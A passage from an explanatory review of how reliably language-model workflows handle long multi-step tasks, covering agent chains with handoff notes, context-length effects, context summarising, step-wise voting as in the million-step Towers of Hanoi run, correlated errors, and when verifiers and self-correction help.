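| 30,000–36,000 | 59.8 | 54.8 | 45.2 |
| 36,000–45,000 | 70.7 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

The main analysis excludes fees because each fee is a percentage of the current balance, so a fee calculated correctly from a wrong balance is still wrong. In the chain, where the context stayed short, the failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. Among those later fees, only 3 of 55 failed when the preceding balance was correct, compared with 283 of 340 when it was wrong.

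The single agent reasoned for longer as its context grew, and 5.1% of its calls hit the output limit, compared with 0.13% in the chain. Those calls could also have distorted the results, so the last column excludes them. Failure still rose steeply without them.

The researchers measured the handoff loss on 100 other ledgers. The model processed twelve transactions, then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one that started from a note averaging 183 tokens. It failed on 5.2% of the non-fee steps with the full history and 2.0% with the note, so on balance the fresh start helped.

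Going by the failure curve, the shorter context should have helped more than it did, and the shortfall was a log-loss of 0.026 per handoff. One of the 100 notes also failed to carry the balance over correctly, which added 0.010 and brought the total handoff loss to 0.036. The loss was 0.077 for shorter notes of 137 tokens and 0.015 for longer ones of 255 tokens. These estimates are rough. The 95% interval around 0.036 runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could be zero or five times the estimate.

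From the curve and the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen calculated that chains of agents handling five transactions each should start to do better at 10 transactions. Resampling the ledgers gave a range of 6 to 27 transactions. Anchan and Sen also predicted how often each design would get all the non-fee steps right and carry every balance over unchanged. The table compares these predictions with the results, in percent, and also shows the share of ledgers with the right final balance.

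| Transactions | Design | Predicted, all steps right | Observed, all steps right | Final balance right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Single agent | 46 | 50 | 49 |
| 20 | Chain | 61 | 69 | 64 |
| 50 | Single agent | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 50 | Chain | 27 | 24 | 18 |
| 100 | Single agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Chain | 7 | 11 | 10 |

The chain did better at every length, and every prediction was within 9 points of the result. At 20 transactions, its lead on final balances was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence was stronger at the two longer lengths, but the chain still did poorly there, getting the final balance wrong on 90% of the longest ledgers.

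Extra computation does not easily explain the chain's lead. Both designs had the same output limit per transaction, and they generated almost the same number of tokens at 100 transactions, although at 20 the chain generated twice as many, mostly in its notes. The chain also stayed ahead when the researchers excluded every ledger on which either design had hit the output limit, but this left only 12 of the longest ledgers.

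Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after all the runs had finished, which weakens the match between prediction and result as evidence. The calculation used no results from the chain, but they could have chosen a method because its prediction fit those results. They also tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they never observed the single agent doing better than the chain. The evidence that the chain does better on long ledgers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a crossover at 10 transactions.

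The experiment also does not show when a chain beats a single prompt. The single agent had to report a balance after every transaction, with little room to reason, and the model never received the whole ledger at once with a large thinking budget. The agent's conversation also contained its own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues found can cause new ones, so the measured curve combines that effect with the effect of length.

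### Does length itself do the damage?

In a separate pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same model 100 arithmetic word problems, each preceded by irrelevant prose. They ran each problem twice at five context loads. Each prompt began with the instruction to end with a line in a fixed format, followed by the prose and then the problem. The table shows failure rates in percent.

| Context load (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
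|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 2,117 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 8,023 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 31,641 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 63,129 | 6.0 | 25.5 |

The model's arithmetic hardly changed over 63,000 tokens, but it followed the format instruction less and less often. At the highest load, it left out the answer line in 51 of 200 responses. A program that reads only that line would reject all 51, although 47 of them contained the right number.

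Whether splitting looks worthwhile depends on what counts as a failure. For the arithmetic alone, the curve was flat as far as the pilot could detect, so splitting would not have helped. If a missing answer line also counts as a failure, the curve rises sharply above about 27,000 tokens. On that measure, with steps of 400 tokens, Anchan and Sen estimate that splitting starts to pay at 103 transactions for a handoff loss of 0.02 and at 131 for a loss of 0.05. With steps of 2,000 tokens, as in work with many tool results, those thresholds fall to 20 and 26 respectively. Repeating the format instruction next to the question might make splitting unnecessary, but they did not test that.

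The padding method comes from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), which tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When long essays separated the evidence from the question, the models sometimes found all the evidence but still failed problems they could solve in a short prompt. Accuracy also fell when the added text was hidden from the models, leaving only a gap in the numbers that mark each token's position. This suggests that length lowers accuracy even without distracting text.

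Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this interpretation. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a code in a long text, stated in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". With neutral text around the code, the model found it at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the surrounding text consisted of similar sentences giving other codes, including different codes for the river, accuracy fell to 11–21%.

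The way models distribute attention offers an explanation. If s* is the score a model gives the evidence and s_j is the score of each other token j, the evidence receives this share of the attention:

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

Thousands of irrelevant tokens with low scores add little to the sum, but a few close copies of the evidence can take most of its share. In five models with up to 3 billion parameters, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how well they recalled the code, while text length (on a log scale) explained 2% to 8%.

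Hiding the neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Liu concludes that the hidden-text test mostly measures how models react to an unfamiliar gap in positions. But visible padding did reduce accuracy on general-knowledge questions, where 4,096 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59% to 36%.

Competition could explain why gpt-oss-20b handled irrelevant prose so much better than a growing ledger. Every transaction in the ledger has a number, an amount and a balance in the same format, so the context fills with near-copies. A handoff note removes most of the old entries. But the tasks also differ in that the word problems did not depend on anything earlier in the context, and the prose contained no mistakes by the model. Testing a ledger with irrelevant text between its entries would help separate these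 explanations.

### How much do newer models lose on long inputs?

In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. The best models have since become much better at finding information in long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a test with eight similar targets hidden in a long text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% at 512,000 to 1 million. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% and 96.3% at those lengths.

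Reasoning over a long text is harder than finding something in it. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Within each type of task, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of text length lowered the predicted score by an average of only 1.7 points.

The loss was 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points when it was spread out. This average difference of about one point is small, although Qin and colleagues describe the decline for scattered evidence as sharp. They compared different questions rather than lengthening the text around the same question, so other differences between the questions may also have affected the result.

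Accuracy falls much further when the number of reasoning steps grows along with the text. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 levels of deduction and then declined. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it up to 12 levels and was close to guessing at 22. All the inputs were well within the models' context windows. Length and depth increased together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

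*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) uses synthetic tasks that vary in difficulty but all have 128,000 tokens of context. Several models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did quite well on the easier versions and much worse on the harder ones, so the length of the text alone did not make them fail.

These results suggest that λ is now small for finding facts, at least in the best models. But none of the studies measured the failure rate per step in a growing conversation, so they do not establish a crossover depth for any current model. The steep curve for gpt-oss-20b does not reliably predict how GPT-6 Astra will perform.

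### Resets and summaries inside one agent

A single agent can also shorten its own context by deleting old tool results, replacing its history with a summary, or doing a subtask in a separate context and keeping only the outcome. In Anchan and Sen's terms, each of these is a handoff, because the agent gives up information in return for a shorter context. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to condense each finished subtask into a short summary. On research and software tasks, it matched or outperformed agents that kept their full history, while using a tenth of the active context.

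In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent filling in itemised expense reports completed 71.0% of them with its full history in the prompt. Keeping only the last five tool calls raised this to 79.0%, and adding a short summary of earlier progress raised it to 91.6%. The full history contained outdated copies of the forms, which led to mistakes. Without the summary, the agent sometimes stopped too early because it had lost track of what it had done.

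Newer and stronger models gain too, though less. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) tests a method that organises the context around the files and other results an agent has produced, and keeps less of the history of how it produced them. The method raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 43.9% to 49.7% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, and from 49% to 56% on the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus.

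Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied why such methods work. Search agents often gave up, or settled for an answer they doubted, long before their context window was full, and they did so more often as failed searches piled up in the history. Telling the agents to keep searching made almost no difference, but shortening the context did. The table shows results for four of the eight setups they compared.

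| Method | Qwen3.5-397B, average accuracy (%) | GLM-4.7, average accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5-397B, tool calls on BrowseComp | GLM-4.7, tool calls on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 51.8 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Summary at a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Recent tool results plus summary | 62.9 | 60.2 | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| Subtasks in separate contexts | 64.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

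Giving subtasks their own contexts worked best for Qwen3.5, the stronger model, but worked less well than either kind of summary for GLM-4.7. All the methods also used many more tool calls, so part of the gain came from searching for longer. To control for this, Xia and colleagues ran the full-history agent several times per question, discarded the runs that ended in doubt and took a vote among the rest. At a similar number of tool calls, the best context method still scored higher on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On a third benchmark, where agents gave up less often, the full-history agent matched or beat it.

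The same caution applies to *ReSum* (2025), in which an agent that summarised its history beat one that kept the full history at every context size up to 128,000 tokens. The full-history agent had to stop when its context was full, while the summarising agent could continue. Being able to continue helps with long searches, but the result does not show that the summaries made each step more accurate.

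A bad summary can cancel the benefit. During one training run in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length did not fit the available context. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. In *CompactionRL* (2026), changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised accuracy on a software benchmark from 49.0% to 55.5%.

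In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can now avoid repeated summarising by keeping notes from one context window to the next and searching earlier windows for details the notes leave out. How an agent manages its history can also affect its score. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, notes that the model scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations. The second setup cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one. Because it changed two things at once, we can't tell how much of the 37-point difference came from the summaries.

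## How far can step-by-step splitting be pushed?

A developer can split a task until each model call does only one step. With several votes on every step, a small model has completed more than a million dependent steps this way without an error. Voting works only if the model gives the right answer to each step more often than any particular wrong answer. It fails if the model usually makes the same mistake on even one step, as happened on a puzzle with fewer than 200 moves.

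### The million-step run

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves.

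Reasoning models that wrote all the moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle in one response usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew even though the prompt gave an explicit rule for every move, so the lack of a strategy does not explain the failures.

In MAKER, each call receives the rules, a solving procedure, the previous move and the current position of all the disks. It returns one move and the new position, which go to the next call, so the millionth prompt is as short as the first. Later steps need to know only the position, so no necessary information is lost between calls unless the model copies the position wrongly.

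A program repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two responses count as the same answer only if they match exactly on both the move and the new position. The program also discards responses that are too long or badly formatted and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They had noticed that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write too much and break the required format, so they treated both as signs of a wrong answer.

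The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason at length before answering. It required a lead of three votes to accept a move and limited each response to 750 tokens. All one million moves were correct.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a step with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a given p, because all the wrong votes go to one answer. Voting until one answer leads by k votes is then a version of the gambler's-ruin problem, in which a gambler wins or loses one coin at a time until they are k coins ahead or behind.

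Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The new sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the same ratio holds for the totals:

P(wrong answer wins) / P(right answer wins) = ((1 − p)/p)^k

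The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

By the product rule, a task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. The table shows the result for one million steps, in percent.

| Lead required (k) | p = 90% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| 3 | 0 | 36 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 99 | over 99.9 |
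| 6 | 15 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 8 | 98 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

At p = 99%, a lead of three leaves about one error per million steps, so the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. A lead of four leaves about one error per 96 million steps. Each additional vote in the lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The lead needed for a success rate t is approximately

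k ≥ ln(s / (−ln t)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of five, the same model would complete a billion steps about 90% of the time. Reaching a lead of k takes an average of about k/(2p − 1) votes, or 4.1 votes for a lead of four at p = 99%. The total number of votes for a task of s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), slightly faster than the number of steps.

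Voting needs more samples when each call does many steps. If each step is right with probability p, a call that does m steps gets all of them right with probability p^m, and long answers rarely match each other exactly. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples needed for each useful vote rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1) compared with one step per call. At p = 99%, this factor is 1.09 for ten steps, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand.

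The paper concludes that one step per call is best, but its formula shows only a small penalty for combining steps until a chunk is long enough to be likely to contain an error. The formula also leaves out the cost of rereading the instructions in every call. Chunks of five or ten steps could therefore be cheaper, but the paper's million-step experiment used only single steps.

### What the run measured

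Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by testing candidates on a random sample of steps and estimating what the whole task would cost with each. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest expected total cost by thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have been even cheaper, but they found OpenAI's service more dependable for a job that needed over 3 million calls.

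The error rate per step did not rise with the number of disks. In the full run, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in about one in 1,000 short responses and about one in ten responses longer than roughly 700 tokens. With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing the task.

That figure depends on the votes being independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never failed the same step twice. But the model probably made at most a few dozen errors in each run, so the test could easily have missed a rare step that fails repeatedly.

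The full run contained such steps. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting. Red-flagging, which discards long or badly formatted responses, reduced that number but hardly changed the average error rate, so its main benefit was to remove errors that the votes shared.

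Besides checking format, the filter rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, which makes it a small verifier written for this puzzle.

One step needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers, the model read the third peg's list from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk when disk 2 was on top. It then illegally moved disk 13 there. The two competing wrong answers both included this move and differed only in where they wrote disk 13 in the list. Votes counted together only if the answers matched exactly, so the wrong votes were split between the two, which made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

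### When the votes share a mistake

A lead chosen for the average step can be too small for a hard one. If the model is right 60% of the time on a step, a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 77% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, a lead of three gives the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten only 2%. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that, in general, when samples are more often wrong than right in this way, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

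*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n coloured pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the solving strategy and each call did one step. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that succeeded. Voting required a lead of three votes, and the last column shows the paper's own method, also called LEAD.

| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
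|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Both models ran at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.2's results with voting jump between 0% and 100% as the puzzle grows, so length does not determine them. The models did most steps almost perfectly but got a few wrong in more than half of their attempts. On the hardest steps for each model, o4-mini typically dropped a piece from a long row of one colour, while GPT-5.2 added one. Language models have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. The disks in Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes their positions easier to copy, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest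 numbering the checkers too.

A program that counted the pieces would reject these boards, just as MAKER's filter rejects a position with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé did not give their voting baseline such a filter, so their result is strong evidence against voting alone but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole. Such a filter would not catch a wrong answer that looks valid.

LEAD gives the model slightly more context at the hard steps. It first samples several one-step answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before, and LEAD takes its votes from these longer attempts. With 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. One step per call can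 therefore be too little, even when the prompt contains all the information required for that step.

The extra context requires many more tokens. For o4-mini with 13 pieces per side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting.

Shared mistakes limit voting on other tasks too. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives the number of independent votes that N correlated attempts are worth:

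N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as about 2.6 independent votes. Assigning a different solving strategy to each attempt did not fix the problem of correlated errors.

Such errors must be very rare for a million-step task to succeed. In one version of Anchan and Sen's model, no number of votes can reduce the error rate per step below ρε, where ε is the failure rate of a single sample. If ε is 0.1%, a 95% chance of completing a million steps would require ρ to be below about 0.00005.

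Using different models may help, depending on why they fail. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and the other models they tested mostly failed at different steps of the checkers puzzle. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models seem more likely to share a misconception about the law than to make the same slip when copying a row of checkers.

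### Tasks without a known rule or an exact answer

Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. The prompt supplied a procedure that determines every move, because the researchers wanted to test whether a model can follow a plan rather than devise one. Each position is just 20 numbers, each step has one right answer, and a program can compare votes exactly. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every step, so they could estimate the error rate beforehand. A short program could solve the puzzle without a language model, so the run is evidence about reliability over many steps, not about problem solving.

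Even with a fixed procedure, voting corrects errors only in the steps it covers. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that converts text into a 128-bit code, through 196 dependent calls. A main copy of the model kept four large numbers in its conversation and told workers what to calculate. Majority votes among three worker samples corrected most arithmetic errors. The remaining failures came overwhelmingly from the main copy, which carried numbers forward wrongly and had no votes to correct it.

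When exact tools did the arithmetic, 21 of the 34 runs that returned a code were correct. Another 71 runs returned no code, though some of these were abandoned during development. MAKER avoids this weakness by voting on the new position as well as the move.

Meyerson and colleagues also made a first attempt to have the model find the steps itself. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other calls voted for the best proposal. The system then solved the parts and combined the results, voting among candidate answers each time. Because the voting calls choose from a list, the candidates don't have to match exactly. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and reached its 95% target for six-digit numbers. But long multiplication has well-known procedures, so this is weak evidence of how the method would perform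 on tasks that nobody yet knows how to split.

*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that finds its own subtasks in practical work with tools. The system arranges the available tools into a hierarchy of capabilities, then uses it to split a task into parts the tools can carry out. The largest gain in success rate over the comparison systems was 40 percentage points. These rates measure success on whole tasks, so they don't show the error rate per step.

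Errors are also harder to detect when the model splits the task itself. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) notes that a subtask the model invents has no known right answer, so the model has to judge its own success. Without special training, models wrote success criteria that did not match what the task required.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that a model that can call itself on subtasks can solve any computable problem with far smaller contexts than a single line of reasoning would need. If each context can hold S tokens, and S is at least the length of the input, the model can carry out computations whose length grows exponentially with S. The proof assumes that every call is correct and allows an enormous number of nested and repeated calls. It does not show how to find a practical split.

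Free-text answers raise another problem, because two correct answers rarely use the same words. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups similar answers, and counts each group's votes. "$5M" and "$5,000,000" then count as the same answer. But the method could also group two answers that differ in one important digit.

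Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that develops AI agents, report that voting among up to 13 samples cut errors on business tasks from 5% to 3.4 per million. The second figure is exactly the industrial "Six Sigma" target that gives the system its name, and verifying it would take millions of graded answers. It is also hard to reconcile with their own analysis, which found an error correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With a 5% error rate per sample, their formula for correlated errors gives a lower limit of about 4,000 errors per million.

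## When does a checker help, and why does it miss errors?

A checker, or verifier, helps when it leads the workflow to fix more errors than its false alarms introduce into correct answers. How many errors it catches depends largely on whether it has evidence the solver lacked. Models that read finished work often approve incorrect work, while model-written tests more often reject valid work.

### Filtering and repair

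A verifier can act as a filter by withholding the answers it rejects or sending them to a person. This can raise the share of released answers that are correct, but not the number of correct answers released.

Let p be the share of answers that are right before the check. The catch rate c is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of right answers that it rejects. The share of released answers that are right is then

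p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c))

A verifier raises the share of released answers that are right whenever it rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose that half of 100 answers are right, and that the verifier rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It releases 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the share that are right rises from 50% to 67%, but users lose 10 right answers.

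The alternative is repair, in which a rejection triggers a new attempt. In the simplest version, the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the fraction above to estimate how often the accepted answer would be right if the solver could try indefinitely. The paper defines the verifier gain as this estimate minus p. In tests of 144 solver-verifier pairs, the verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three.

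Retrying until an answer passes is risky on tasks that the solver cannot do. A verifier that catches 80% of wrong answers accepts a single wrong answer 20% of the time. If the solver makes five wrong attempts and the verifier judges each independently, the chance that at least one is accepted rises to 67%.

### When does repair pay?

Two more rates determine whether a round of repair helps. The fix rate r is the share of rejected wrong answers that the new attempt corrects. The breakage rate b is the share of rejected correct answers that the new attempt replaces with wrong ones.

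Of the right answers, the verifier rejects a share f, and the new attempt spoils a share b of those, so p(1 − fb) survive. Of the wrong answers, the verifier catches a share c, and the new attempt fixes a share r of those, which adds (1 − p)cr. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, adds the two together:

success after the check = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Dastidar states the formula for one step of a task, but it works equally well for a finished answer. The check helps only if

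(1 − p)cr > pfb

The same verifier can therefore help a weak solver and harm a strong one. The table shows what happens to 100 answers from each solver when c is 60%, f is 20%, and both r and b are 50%.

| | Weak solver | Strong solver |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 15 | 3 |
| Right answers rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 | 9 |
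| Right after the check | 60 | 84 |

Most of the strong solver's answers are already right, so the check has few errors to fix and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. With these rates, the check stops helping once the solver's accuracy, p, reaches 75%.

The effect of a checker also depends on what the workflow does after a rejection. Suppose all tasks are equally hard and the workflow discards the rejected answer and starts again. The new attempt is right with probability p, so r equals p, b equals 1 − p, and the condition reduces to c > f for any solver. The verifier in the table would then raise the strong solver's success rate from 90% to 93.6% instead of lowering it to 84%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a fresh attempt will usually fix fewer errors than this suggests, but it will also spoil fewer right answers.

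A model can fail to fix a wrong draft even after judging it incorrect. Cheng and colleagues found that, in such cases, gpt-oss-20b still did much worse on an arithmetic puzzle than it did without a draft. Some of Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without a draft, although the comparison used only the cases they had judged correctly.

Dastidar measured three of the four rates for Leni, an AI analyst that Dastidar's company sells. Claude Opus 4.6 edited 397 spreadsheets, a program recalculated them, and a small model trained as a verifier compared the results with the instructions. The verifier caught 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets (a catch rate of 20%), and the system fixed 6 of those 8 (a fix rate of 75%). The verifier rejected none of the 357 correct spreadsheets, so the observed false-alarm rate was zero.

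Catching more errors would have helped more than fixing a larger share of those caught. If the verifier had caught all 40 errors and the fix rate had stayed the same, 30 spreadsheets would have been repaired instead of 6. Fixing every error that the verifier did catch would have repaired only 8.

### What new evidence does a verifier bring?

A verifier that knows nothing the solver didn't know can only reconsider the same information. The table compares five common kinds of verifier.

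| Verifier | What it adds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | A second look at the answer | It has the same knowledge and sees the reasoning that led to the error |
| Same model, fresh context | A second look without the earlier conversation | It has the same knowledge and habits |
| Different model | Other knowledge and habits | It may share misconceptions or be less capable |
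| Tests written by a model | Results of running the work against explicit conditions | The conditions may misstate the task |
| Execution or recalculation | What the work actually does | It may do the wrong thing without an error |

Claude Opus wrote formulas with a software library that does not compute them, so it could not see their values. Dastidar's system obtained those values by recalculating the formulas. But recalculation alone does not show whether a formula answers the question, and 32 wrong spreadsheets still passed the comparison that followed.

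In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a small program checks the equations that a model writes while it reasons. Each check takes only about 22 to 25 milliseconds, and most of the overhead comes from the model's revisions. Accuracy improved among the answers in which the program found an inconsistency. The program can't check claims that the model doesn't write as equations.

How much a verifier helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found larger gains from verification on mathematics, logic problems and Sudoku than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one. Checking a fact usually requires knowing it, so a model that doesn't know enough to answer a factual question usually can't check the answer either.

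### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, with no outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For the last column, the process instead used an answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right.

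| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
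| Llama 2 70B | Everyday knowledge | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

An answer key catches every wrong answer and never rejects a right one, so using it as the checker can't make the results worse. On multiple-choice questions, each rejection also rules out an option. Several earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on an answer key. Without one, the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, and on the mathematics problems GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

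The wording of the review prompt explains part of the drop in scores. Llama 2's mathematics score fell to 43.5% after one review when the prompt asked it to "report any serious problems you find", but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify and explain its answer. The drops for GPT-4 are less certain because Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 questions of each type.

A weak first prompt can make self-correction look useful too. In an earlier study, scores on a writing task rose from 44.0% to 67.0% after self-correction. Huang and colleagues put the task's full requirements into the first prompt and got 81.8% with a single call. Applying the same self-correction to those answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

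*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them. It placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Averaged over 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the rate of correct final answers was 64.5% lower when the mistake appeared in the model's own answer. Adding "Wait" after the mistake closed 89.3% of that gap, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so unprompted.

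Tsui had inserted those mistakes. When the models had made and missed the mistakes themselves, presenting the mistakes as the user's text led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Changing who appears to have made an error therefore seems to fix a small share of real errors.

Reasoning models now do much of this checking before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a further check by the same model, possibly because they had already checked their work.

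A reasoning model's built-in checks may not change its answers much. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight reasoning models on mathematics and found that most reflections after the first answer confirmed it. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Training can improve a model's checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B became much better at recovering from partly corrupted reasoning after training on verification, but improved little after training only on solving problems. The 2023 result is therefore not a permanent limit on language models, though asking a current model to check its answer again still gives it no new facts.

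### Does a fresh context or a different model help?

A verifier that has not seen the earlier conversation may be less likely to defend the conclusions reached in it. This is plausible, but the few direct tests do not establish it.

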